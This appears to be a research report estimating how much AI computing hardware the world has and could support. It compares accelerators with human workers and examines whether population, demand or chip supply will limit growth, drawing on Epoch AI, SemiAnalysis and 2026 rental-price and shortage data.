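The estimated penalty for speed comes from the chat test, and SemiAnalysis warns that its results at 50 tokens per second are only indicative. The test also ran without speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. Commercial services probably use it, so they lose less throughput. Fast output takes a lot of computing for agents too. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 GB200 vs GB300*, a GB300 running coding sessions handled about 30,000 tokens per second while each user received 111. Nearly all of those 30,000 tokens were input that the system had already processed. At the median request's ratio of input to output, only about 140 per second were new output, enough for one or two agents writing at 111 tokens per second.

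The length of the text an agent works with could matter as much as its speed. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. At 20 tokens per second for each agent, they could run a billion agents with the shorter prompts or 25 million with the longer ones. The lower figure is too low for real agents because it assumes that the accelerators process every prompt from the beginning. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed on B300s, more than 90% of the input was already cached.

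Some users need far less computing than an always-on agent would use. Shiller assumes that a "virtual friend", an AI companion with a lasting personality, would be active for 6 hours a week, because most people spend little time with their friends and the companion has no obvious reason to run when its user is away. That is one twenty-eighth of the hours an always-on agent would run. Shiller says that if computing became cheap enough, the companion might run much longer or think at length about every remark.

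### How many workers is an accelerator worth?

An agent's token rate doesn't measure how much work it does. Several writers have tried instead to express computing capacity as an equivalent number of people, and their estimates differ by a factor of about 100.

Milkweed's *Compute as People* starts from tests by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. People and AI models attempted the same software tasks, and about $80 of AI use matched 13 hours of human work, or $6 an hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that, so Milkweed concludes that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour. Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 amounted to about 4 million H100e, which could do the work of 8 million people at any moment. Milkweed's figure of 1% comes from comparing this with the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

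The comparison undercounts the machines, because they can work around the clock and people can't. Over a whole day, those chips would match 24 million people working eight hours each, or 2.4% of knowledge workers. On the other hand, Amazon's price was far above the $2.40 an hour that Dylan Patel has seen AI companies pay. At that rent, $6 buys two and a half hours on an H100, which cuts the number of workers to a fifth. (AI companies also charge more than their computing costs, which pushes the estimate back up.)

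Epoch AI counts tokens. It estimates that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for inference in the autumn of 2025 and that GPT-5, then its main model, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then converts tokens into workdays in two ways:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, which is 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. GPT-5 would then equal 80 million workers.
- GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for METR tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day's work. GPT-5 would then equal 2.4 to 24 million workers.

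Combining the two gives 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Like Milkweed's estimate, this covers only tasks the models can already do.

Other estimates compare hardware with the brain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match what a brain does. Depending on the method, he found figures from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. At 10¹⁵, the inference hardware in the GPT-5 estimate would match only about 100,000 people. (The article calls this 500 times fewer than 7 million, but its own numbers give about 70.)

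*A Person of Compute*, by the programmer George Hotz, defined one "person" of compute in April 2023 as 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That took 64 A100s in one large rack, which drew about 30 kilowatts and cost about $250,000. On this scale, training GPT-4 took about 100 person-years, and a computer that cost as much as the International Space Station would equal 400,000 people.

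For all four, the next table shows how many people working eight hours a day would match one H100e running around the clock, and how many would match the roughly 32 million H100e that existed in mid-2026 if they did nothing but inference.

| Estimate | Method | Workers per H100e | Workers matched by the mid-2026 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens per day of work | 15 (0.8 to 600) | 470 million |
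| Milkweed | Cost of completed tasks | 6 | 190 million |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second | Hardware | 0.7 | 23 million |
| Hotz | Hardware | 0.15 | 5 million |

The two estimates based on completed work are much closer than they first appear, and both are far above the hardware comparisons. Language models seem to need fewer operations than a brain for the tasks they can do. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens per second, it would use between 10¹² and 5 × 10¹² operations per second, at least 200 times below Carlsmith's central figure. Accelerators gain only part of that advantage, because they run at a small fraction of their rated speed during inference.

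The work-based estimates are more useful for judging demand, since an employer pays for finished work regardless of how it compares with a brain. But they are imprecise, because the number of tokens in an hour's work varies at least tenfold between tasks. An always-on agent at 20 tokens per second writes 1.7 million tokens a day, which by the METR range is the work of between a fifth of a person and two people. A company that wanted the output of ten employees might need between five and fifty such agents.

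### Is each person using more?

OpenAI's hardware per user has grown slowly. At the end of 2024, it had 386,000 H100e and ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users, which is one H100e for every 780 users. A year later, it had one for every 575. Its computing capacity more than quadrupled that year, but the number of users roughly tripled.

Messages from ChatGPT users followed a similar pattern, rising from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a day a year later, according to Epoch AI. Most of that nearly sixfold rise came from new users.

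The number of tokens processed has grown faster. Epoch AI reports that Google's monthly total and an estimate for the whole industry both rose about tenfold in a year. But Google's growth may have slowed. Its monthly total rose from 980 trillion tokens in July 2025 to about 3,200 trillion by the following spring, a little over threefold in roughly ten months. These totals also include text that people never asked for, such as the summaries above Google's search results, and much of that text may come from small models that need little hardware.

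The heaviest use is at technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per person per day, including everything their agents read. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI. Over 250 working days, that is $75,000 a year, twice what it costs to own and run a whole Rubin package. But the $300 is a limit, not an average, and it includes the AI company's profit.

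Few people use AI in this way. In June 2026, Brockman put the number of agent users at 10 or 20 million and said the depth of use was "tiny compared to where we're going". Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five American workers now delegates tasks to AI, which would be around 30 million people. The two figures probably measure different things, since someone can delegate a task to an ordinary chatbot. Agents already bring in a lot of money for the number of people who use them. Quilici and colleagues say that OpenAI's business revenue from agents overtook its revenue from ChatGPT in April 2026.

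More tokens per person don't necessarily mean more accelerators per person. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Someone who kept doing the same tasks would therefore need less hardware each year. So far, though, many users have moved on to harder tasks and better models. Big Technology reported that Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told the same conference as Brockman that "we're outrunning the efficiency improvements in our appetite".

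It isn't clear whether heavy users' computing use is starting to level off. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people for months, but the Meta and Apple figures are snapshots and the industry totals mix old users with new ones. Limits also make it hard to tell how much people would use without them. Apple's engineers have a spending limit, and Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at busy times of day. Levie expects companies to save the most expensive models for managing and reviewing work and to use cheaper ones for the rest. If he is right, spending per person could flatten while the number of tokens keeps rising.

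## Does a fixed population put a ceiling on AI growth?

A fixed population could slow the growth of AI computing but probably wouldn't stop it. If the world kept exactly one accelerator per person, owners would still replace old ones with better ones, and total capacity would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of today's 2.5-fold. The world may also build more than one per person, because training, research and automated work don't depend directly on population size.

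### The argument

The case for a ceiling has four steps:

1. AI has grown largely because companies added accelerators.
2. One person can make use of only so many.
3. The number of people hardly grows.
4. So the number of accelerators can double only a few more times, and then the growth of AI slows sharply.

The number of doublings left depends on how many packages each person needs. There were 20 million packages in late 2025, so reaching one per person would take 8.7 doublings. Running one always-on agent for everyone would take about 166 million packages, which is three doublings away. If the number of packages grew 1.6-fold a year, it would reach 166 million around 2030.

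This argument is informal, but Shiller comes close to it for one kind of AI. He expects the number of AI friends, secretaries and game characters to depend on the number of people, though the number of AIs in other uses may not. He also expects people's interest in such systems and comfort with them to limit their number before computing power does, since chipmakers have met demand for half a century.

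A simple equation shows what the argument assumes:

accelerators = population × accelerators per person + accelerators with no individual user

The argument treats accelerators per person as a constant and leaves out the last term.

### How much growth comes from adding accelerators?

Effective compute measures how much useful AI work the world's hardware can do:

effective compute = number of accelerators × performance per accelerator × algorithmic efficiency

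Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers find a smaller model that does the same job or software that keeps the hardware busier. The three factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. The long-run rate for each of the first two is about 1.6-fold a year.

The third rate is the hardest to measure. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but Epoch AI has found rates anywhere from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then doubled as Blackwell chips took over. Dividing 13 by 1.49 to remove the hardware gains leaves a fall of nearly 9-fold a year, which still includes the effect of companies undercutting one another.

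Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to isolate technical progress from those other causes. They reran their analysis on three more benchmarks and got broadly similar but much noisier results. The table uses 3-fold a year as a cautious assumption and 9-fold as a high one. Its last column gives the share of all doublings that came from more accelerators.

| | Number of accelerators | Performance of each | Algorithms | Total growth | Share from number |
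|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run yearly trend, hardware only | 1.6 | 1.6 | – | 2.6 | 50% |
| January to September 2025 against a year earlier | 1.29 | 2.2 | – | 2.8 | 25% |
| Google's TPUs, third quarter of 2026 against the second | 1.65 | 1.2 | – | 2.0 | 72% |
| Long-run trend, cautious algorithms | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3 | 7.7 | 23% |
| Long-run trend, fast algorithms | 1.6 | 1.6 | 9 | 23 | 15% |

The first step of the argument is therefore about half right for hardware and mostly wrong for effective compute. It fits some companies better than others. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing grew around 4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. About four-fifths of its growth, in doublings, came from running more hardware. (The number of packages grew less than the power did, because newer packages draw more.)

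Growth in the number of accelerators could also slow for reasons unrelated to population. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that AI grew so fast partly because chip factories already existed and could switch to AI chips, and that such one-off advantages will run out. Its figure of 1,000-fold growth in the world's AI computing since the start of 2022 looks too high, since Epoch's rate of 3.3-fold a year would give roughly 160-fold by the spring of 2026.

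### If the number stopped at one per person

Suppose the world has 8.3 billion accelerators, each lasts five years, and each year's model is 1.6 times as powerful as the previous year's. Owners replace a fifth of the stock every year. If the oldest accelerators have a performance of 1, the five age groups have 1, 1.6, 2.6, 4.1 and 6.6, which add up to 15.8. A year later, a new group with 10.5 has replaced the oldest, so the sum is 25.3. Total performance has grown by a factor of 1.6, although the number of accelerators hasn't changed.

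Capacity would then double every 18 months, compared with every nine months now. Over ten years, it would grow about 110-fold, rather than about 9,500-fold at the present rate. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.8-fold a year instead of 7.7-fold.

The first years would be worse than that average. If sales had grown 1.6-fold a year until the stop, most accelerators would still be new, and only 6% would be due for replacement in the first year. Sales would fall by 85%, and capacity would grow by 14% that year and 31% the next. Growth would then speed up as the large recent batches came due for replacement. Owners could smooth this out by replacing some accelerators early, but chip designers would still face a severe slump.

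The 1.6-fold rate also depends on packages getting bigger. A Rubin does the work of nine H100s partly because it has twice as many large dies and uses more than twice the power. If the number of dies or the amount of power per person were fixed instead of the number of packages, computing would grow more slowly.

| Fixed for each person | Yearly growth in H100e | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 1.6-fold | 1.5 years |
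| Large processor dies | 1.46-fold | 1.8 years |
| Electricity | 1.4-fold | 2.1 years |
| Spending on complete systems | 1.2-fold | 3.8 years |

The row for dies compares the H100 with Rubin over four years. The last two rows use the efficiency trend at the largest data centres and the fall in installed cost per H100e from the H100 to Rubin.

Memory could also hold growth back, because inference often runs only as fast as memory allows. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory size and bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, growing about 23% a year. Even so, inference capacity grew much faster than H100e over the past year.

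### Inference capacity grew faster than raw computing

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests from agents a chip can serve at once. Each modeled request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already cached and about 1,000 new tokens to process. A chip's score therefore depends not only on its arithmetic speed but also on its memory capacity, how fast it reads memory and exchanges data with other chips, and whether it can use shorter number formats.

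Nine days later, Li combined the index with Epoch's sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, the agentic inference capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew an estimated 4.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while their peak 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold.

Blackwell accounts for most of the difference. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Blackwell chips made up half of the world's 8-bit capacity by mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity for agents. By the index, one GB300 serves eight times as many requests as an H200. The number of packages probably grew only about 1.6-fold that year, so the average package became nearly three times as useful for agents. Measured in doublings, a count of packages left out more than two-thirds of the growth, and even a count in H100e left out more than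 a third.

The index describes what the hardware could do in theory. When Epoch tested it on the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. That error wouldn't change the growth rate if older chips fell short by the same proportion, but older chips may come closer to their predicted throughput because engineers have had longer to tune software for them. In Artificial Analysis's coding-agent test, a GB300 served 41 times as many agents as an H200. Any error in that test would be in the other direction, because nobody had specially tuned the H200.

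The pace is unlikely to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, so capacity from new sales is growing more slowly than the total stock. If that continues, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate. In Epoch's model, Rubin also has only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, a much smaller increase than from the H200 to the GB300.

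### Accelerators without a user

The argument's second step has two weaknesses. One is that the number of accelerators a person needs depends on how they use AI, ranging from less than a thousandth of one for occasional chat to two for a hundred always-on agents. Setting the ceiling at one per person therefore means assuming how people will use AI.

The other is that a lot of hardware has no individual user. About half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 went to research and training, and the size of a training run doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown roughly 5-fold a year since 2020. That is twice the growth rate of world capacity, so it can't continue indefinitely without crowding out all other uses, but that limit doesn't depend on population.

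The location of accelerators also depends only loosely on population. About 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the mid-2026 stock is divided in the same way, there is one H100e for every 15 people in the United States and one for every 440 in China. American data centres serve customers everywhere, so Americans don't use all of this capacity. But if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the country would have one H100e per resident by about 2029.

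### Agents as users

The third step is true of people, since the world adds only about 70 million a year, less than 1% of its population. But few people use agents so far. Greg Brockman estimated in mid-2026 that there were 10 or 20 million users, and that number could double about nine times before everyone had an agent.

Agents can also call models without waiting for a person to type. OpenRouter, a platform that connects customers to many companies' models, sorts its traffic into human, agentic and mixed using signs such as the time between requests. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, agents' token use on the platform overtook people's in February 2026. It has since grown 14-fold, while people's has grown 2.8-fold, so agents now use about five times as many tokens.

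That ratio overstates the hardware agents need. On OpenRouter, agents processed a seven-day average of 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens are cached text from earlier steps. Without the cached text, the agents' total falls to 1.1 trillion at most. The cache still takes up memory, and OpenRouter is only one platform, but the data don't yet show that agents need five times as much computing as people.

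In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used forecasts of HBM shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many accelerators the industry could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each could run. With today's best models, the hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Running without a break, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

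Running one agent for everyone would therefore take only about two doublings of 2027's hardware on the cheaper model, but between five and a half and eight on the best models. A ceiling of one agent per person would shift by several doublings depending on which model people chose.

Huawei has a much higher forecast of 900 billion active agents by 2035, about 100 per person, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei forecasts billions of agents will dominate AI traffic by 2035*. If they all ran constantly, with 50 on each accelerator, they would need 18 billion GB300s. Huawei sells AI hardware, so it benefits if customers expect such numbers. Many of the agents might also run for only a few minutes a day.

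### What people will pay for

The best defence of the ceiling argument is that somebody has to want what AI agents produce and pay for it. An agent that uses a model isn't a customer in the way a person is. Training has no individual user, but developers have to earn its cost back from people and companies. A factory's agents may negotiate with a supplier's agents all night, but the factory makes money only if somebody buys its products.

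Human attention limits some uses of AI. An agent writing 20 tokens per second produces about 900 words a minute, while most people read around 250, so a single agent can write more than its owner can read. More agents are useful only if other software checks their work, or if a long effort leads to a short result, such as a repaired program or a recommendation. Many office jobs have short results, so attention limits chat and entertainment more than it limits automated work.

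Money limits the number of accelerators, including those without a user. A Rubin currently costs about $37,000 a year to own and run. If people and companies spent a tenth of world output on AI computing, they could support about 320 million Rubins at that price, or one for every 26 people. This limit rises when computing gets cheaper or the economy grows, and AI may cause both.

Demand might fall short even sooner. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware they project served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to 5.3 trillion a year. The leading AI developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing 5-fold a year. Companies may therefore be adding hardware faster than demand grows. A glut would probably lower prices, which would attract some of the missing demand.

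Shiller expects plentiful computing to lead to large numbers of AI systems that each add a little value to a large project. That seems plausible for H100e, which keep getting cheaper, but less so for packages, because the value added by one such system wouldn't cover the price of a $170,000 Rubin.

### When cheaper computing raises total use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists now call this the Jevons effect, and people in the AI industry often expect it to keep demand for accelerators growing.

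Whether a fixed population puts a ceiling on AI growth depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose AI becomes ten times as efficient and its price falls to a tenth. If buyers then use *v* times as much AI, they need *v*/10 times as much hardware.

| Price elasticity of demand | Growth in AI use after a 10-fold price fall | Change in hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | falls to about a third |
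| 1 | 10-fold | none |
| 1.5 | 32-fold | grows 3.2-fold |

Elasticity here is the exponent on 10 that gives the growth in use. If it is above 1, the Jevons effect holds and better efficiency increases the number of accelerators. If it is below 1, better efficiency reduces the number, and the ceiling on accelerators per person falls over time.

Prices have fallen fast enough to test this. In the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology. If that price fell 13-fold in a year while developers' revenue grew 5-fold, customers bought about 65 times as much AI, measured at constant quality. That implies an elasticity of about 1.6.

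The true figure is probably lower, because some of the year's revenue growth came from new model capabilities and from new customers who would have come without a price cut. That growth isn't a Jevons effect, but it still requires more hardware, so the estimate is a better guide to total demand than to how demand responds to price.

Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If so, the best models will become more expensive, and many ordinary users will move to smaller, cheaper ones. Epoch expects those smaller models to catch up quickly with today's best, so ordinary users could get better AI while each using less hardware.

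The Jevons effect looks strongest where agents do the work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. The researchers presumably don't pay for it, so their usage gives some idea of how much people use agents when price hardly matters. Monthly doubling would mean about 4,000-fold growth in a year, so it has to slow down soon. OpenAI's researchers are also very unlike typical users.

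Ordinary chat shows much less sign of it. Most of the growth in ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025 came from new users. Most users pay nothing, so cheaper computing can't lower their price. It can only lead OpenAI to loosen its limits or give them a better model. A better model may need more hardware per message, but someone who has four questions a day won't ask forty just because the answers cost less to produce.

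Brockman told the Big Technology conference in June that "there just is not going to be enough compute in the world" to satisfy all demand. He may well be right about demand at a price of zero. If users have to pay enough to cover the hardware, the evidence supports his claim for coding and similar work over the next few years, but hardly at all for chat.

### Data traffic and electricity

Mobile data gives some idea of what happens when people approach the limit of what they can use. Worldwide traffic grew by well over 50% a year around 2019 and by roughly 20% in 2025. Much of it is video, and a person can watch only so many hours a day. Sharper pictures used to add traffic even when viewing time stayed the same, but most people can't see much further improvement on a phone screen. Growth has slowed but not stopped, and traffic per person is still rising in most countries.

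Electricity use per person has levelled off or fallen in several rich countries. In the United States it peaked in the mid-2000s and then fell by 5 to 10%, while in Britain it fell by more than a quarter. Two reasons were more efficient lights and appliances and the loss of heavy industry. Britons still buy steel and aluminium, but other countries now use the electricity to make them.

People kept getting more out of each kilowatt-hour during the plateau. Total American electricity use was nearly flat from 2007 to 2021, while the economy grew by about a quarter. A fixed number of accelerators would similarly produce more as their performance improved, but the growth would be much faster. American output per kilowatt-hour rose by less than 2% a year, while performance per package rises by about 60% a year.

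Other rich countries never levelled off at the same point. South Korea's electricity use per person has roughly doubled since 2000, largely because of its factories. Iceland's rose from under 30,000 kilowatt-hours a year in 2005 to over 50,000 by 2010, about four times the American level. That increase came from aluminium smelters rather than homes. Companies built the smelters there to use the cheap power, and they sell the metal abroad.

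Chat is like household electricity use, because a person has only so many questions to ask or rooms to light. Training and automated work are more like smelting, since their scale depends on how much the world will buy. Data centres, like smelters, are now adding to American electricity use, which is growing again after its long plateau.

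## Will physical limits bind before demand stops growing?

Supply already limits AI computing. In 2026 buyers wanted more accelerators than factories could make, and TSMC expects a worse shortage in 2027. If demand holds up, the world could have a billion H100 equivalents between 2030 and 2032 and one per person between 2035 and 2040. A billion physical accelerator packages is unlikely before about 2040, and buyers would probably run out of money before factories ran out of capacity.

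### How to recognise a shortage

When supply is the limit, customers wait, sellers turn down orders and chip rents rise, whereas a lack of demand leaves chips idle and lowers rents. Rising rents for old chips are especially useful evidence of a supply limit, because they suggest that buyers can't get enough of the new ones.

Posted rents can lag behind the market. Companies that rent out accelerators by the hour usually keep a fixed price until nearly all or almost none of their chips are rented, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), so the share of chips rented out changes before the price does. Most renting happens under private contracts of six months or more, whose prices aren't publicly listed.

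Orders can exceed actual demand, because customers who expect rationing order more than they need. Dylan Patel says that Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% too much from TSMC and cut back during the year.

### The shortage of 2026

Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors the company's most advanced lines could meet only about a third of demand. Maruccia also cites a report by The Information that TSMC had refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips. The refusals are better evidence of a shortage than Wei's figure, because the demand he described may include inflated orders.

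TSMC has since tried to allow for inflated orders. On its October earnings call, it said it checks customers' plans against their finances, construction sites and available electricity, and had sent a team to the United States to look. Its own estimate of demand still exceeded supply. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that TSMC saw no sign of slowing demand and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

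TSMC has reason to reassure investors, but it is also spending its own money on new factories based on this forecast. SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that the company was building and equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with the usual four or five. TSMC's capacity used to grow by less than 10% a year.

Rents show how quickly the market changed. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) describes how H100 rents fell as more than 300 companies began offering GPUs. Rents began rising in late 2025, although most observers had expected Blackwell's arrival to push them down further. The table combines several indices, so only figures from the same index are directly comparable.

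| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis |
| 25 May 2026 | $2.94 | Ornn index, at its peak |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual transactions |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |

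The May figure comes from LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026), which reports that rental rates fell 3 to 9% soon afterwards. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The gap between the October figures shows how much advertised prices can overstate what customers pay.

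Rents rose faster for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that from January to October, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the figures, using Ornn's data. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%, 111% and 143% for the same data. One of the two may have confused the rise in rents with a separate comparison against normal depreciation. Either way, all three chips cost much more to rent by October than in January, and even the six-year-old A100 cost slightly more.

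In Ornn's index, H100 and B200 rents were also about 23% below their January level at one point in the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis's contract prices were rising. The two may cover different parts of the market. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about contracts, but it also arranges some rentals and sells research to investors.

By late November, the implied rental price of a B200 was $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is about five times the hourly cost of owning and running a Blackwell package. Most customers pay far less under long contracts, so the figure mainly reflects what some customers will pay for capacity at short notice.

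### Booked chips and busy chips

In March, SemiAnalysis found that hourly rentals had sold out for every type of GPU and that customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. It asked companies for just 64 H100s or H200s, and half had none left.

Chips can be fully booked and still sit idle. SemiAnalysis says that customers were holding on to capacity because they feared losing it, and that some were subletting parts of their clusters. Operators rarely publish how often rented chips are in use. Even busy chips run far below their rated speed. Meta, for example, reported using 38 to 43% of its H100s' rated arithmetic speed while training Llama 3.1. If the shortage eased, customers would have less reason to hoard, and some unused capacity would return to the market.

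Microsoft's results are a better test of whether customers use new capacity. Its cloud business, Azure, grew 42% year on year in the quarter that ended in June and 48% in the next. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* quotes the analyst Dan Ives as saying, "The capacity landed and demand filled it." Microsoft would probably have sold more if it had had more capacity. Stanciuc's *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (2026) reports that in July the company was giving its own Copilot assistant priority over Azure's customers for chips. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* (2026) reports that Microsoft spent less than planned in the September quarter because other cloud companies delivered capacity late.

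### Signs of weaker demand

Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) reports that, in the same Microsoft results, the value of new commercial contracts fell 12% from a year earlier. The backlog of signed contracts stayed at about $677 billion after a long rise. A few very large contracts can move these figures, so one quarter is weak evidence that demand is slowing. But if bookings kept falling while capacity grew, Azure would eventually run out of customers for the new capacity.

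Cancelled projects are harder to interpret, because both oversupply and shortages can cause them. In March 2025, analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of data-centre projects, which they attributed to oversupply. A year later, Microsoft was rationing chips. According to SemiAnalysis, some operators delayed or abandoned projects in early 2026 because expensive memory had led server makers to raise their prices sharply, and the projects no longer promised a good enough return.

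A more serious doubt is that some of the demand for accelerators depends on investors, who could stop paying before users do. Patel says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest customers of most companies building AI data centres. OpenAI accounted for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the September quarter. Patel's interviewer calculated that the two AI companies' latest funding rounds alone would cover a year of their computing costs.

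But users are also paying more. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion around March, according to SemiAnalysis. Overall, the evidence for a supply limit in 2026 is strong, but it doesn't help much in predicting demand in 2030.

### Five forecasts

Forecasters have named different limits, partly because they were forecasting different things.

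| Forecast | What it covers | Main figure | Limit it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | The largest training run | 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030 | Electricity, then chips |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | World shipments of accelerators | 100 million H100e in 2028, several hundred million in 2030 | Electricity |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | World stock | 100 million H100e in December 2027 | None before 2028 |
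| Dylan Patel, 2026 | AI systems made in a year | 200 gigawatts in 2030 | EUV tools, from 2028 or 2029 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | Progress in AI | Appreciable slowing from 2027 | Diminishing returns |

Epoch AI asked whether the computing used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Its ratios imply that such a run would need about 22 million H100e. Epoch estimated that manufacturers could supply 100 million for training, with a range of 20 to 400 million.

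The other two limits it studied were data and latency. Developers could have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens to train on by 2030, counting images, video and audio. Latency limits training because each step has to finish before the next one starts, and beyond a certain point, processing more text in each step hardly improves the result. Both limits would make additional accelerators less useful for training, which the chip industry would experience as weak demand. Developers could still use the same hardware for inference.

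Epoch AI's electricity estimate already looks too low. Epoch expected American data centres to have capacity for about 30 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, up from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023. By mid-2026, AI was drawing about 30 gigawatts worldwide. If the United States had its usual 72% share of the hardware, AI there was already drawing about 22 gigawatts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader forecast in the *Situational Awareness* chapter "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster". He expected investment to roughly double every year and accelerators to need about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. His forecast can now be compared with the first results.

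| | Forecast in 2024 | Estimate now |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators shipped in 2024 | 5–10 million H100e | 5.3 million |
| Accelerators shipped in 2026 | tens of millions of H100e | about 30 million |
| AI investment in 2026 | $500 billion | a little over $1 trillion |
| Largest site in 2026 | 1 million H100e | 1.5 million (Colossus 2) |
| AI's share of American electricity in 2026 | 5% | 4–5%, at full load |

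His forecast for hardware was close, but the industry is spending twice as much as he expected. Part of the difference is spending on data centres and turbines due in later years.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2030 is much less certain. Meeting it would take $8 trillion in that year, nearly 7% of today's world output, and as much electricity as the United States now produces. He also thought a company such as Microsoft might earn $100 billion a year from AI by about 2026. Azure's sales now run at $133 billion a year, but that figure includes ordinary cloud services.

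Romeo Dean wrote the computing forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. He started with 10 million H100e in March 2025 and assumed that chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year and chip performance 1.35-fold, so total computing power would grow about 2.2-fold a year. That implies about 28 million H100e by mid-2026, slightly below Epoch's estimate of 31 to 33 million. At the current growth rate, the world would pass 100 million H100e a few months earlier than Dean forecast.

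Patel's forecast is too recent to test properly. He argues that the limit has moved from packaging to electricity to chips, and will be ASML's output of EUV tools by 2028 or 2029. His forecast of 200 gigawatts a year would require using every EUV tool for AI, though ASML now plans to expand faster than he expected.

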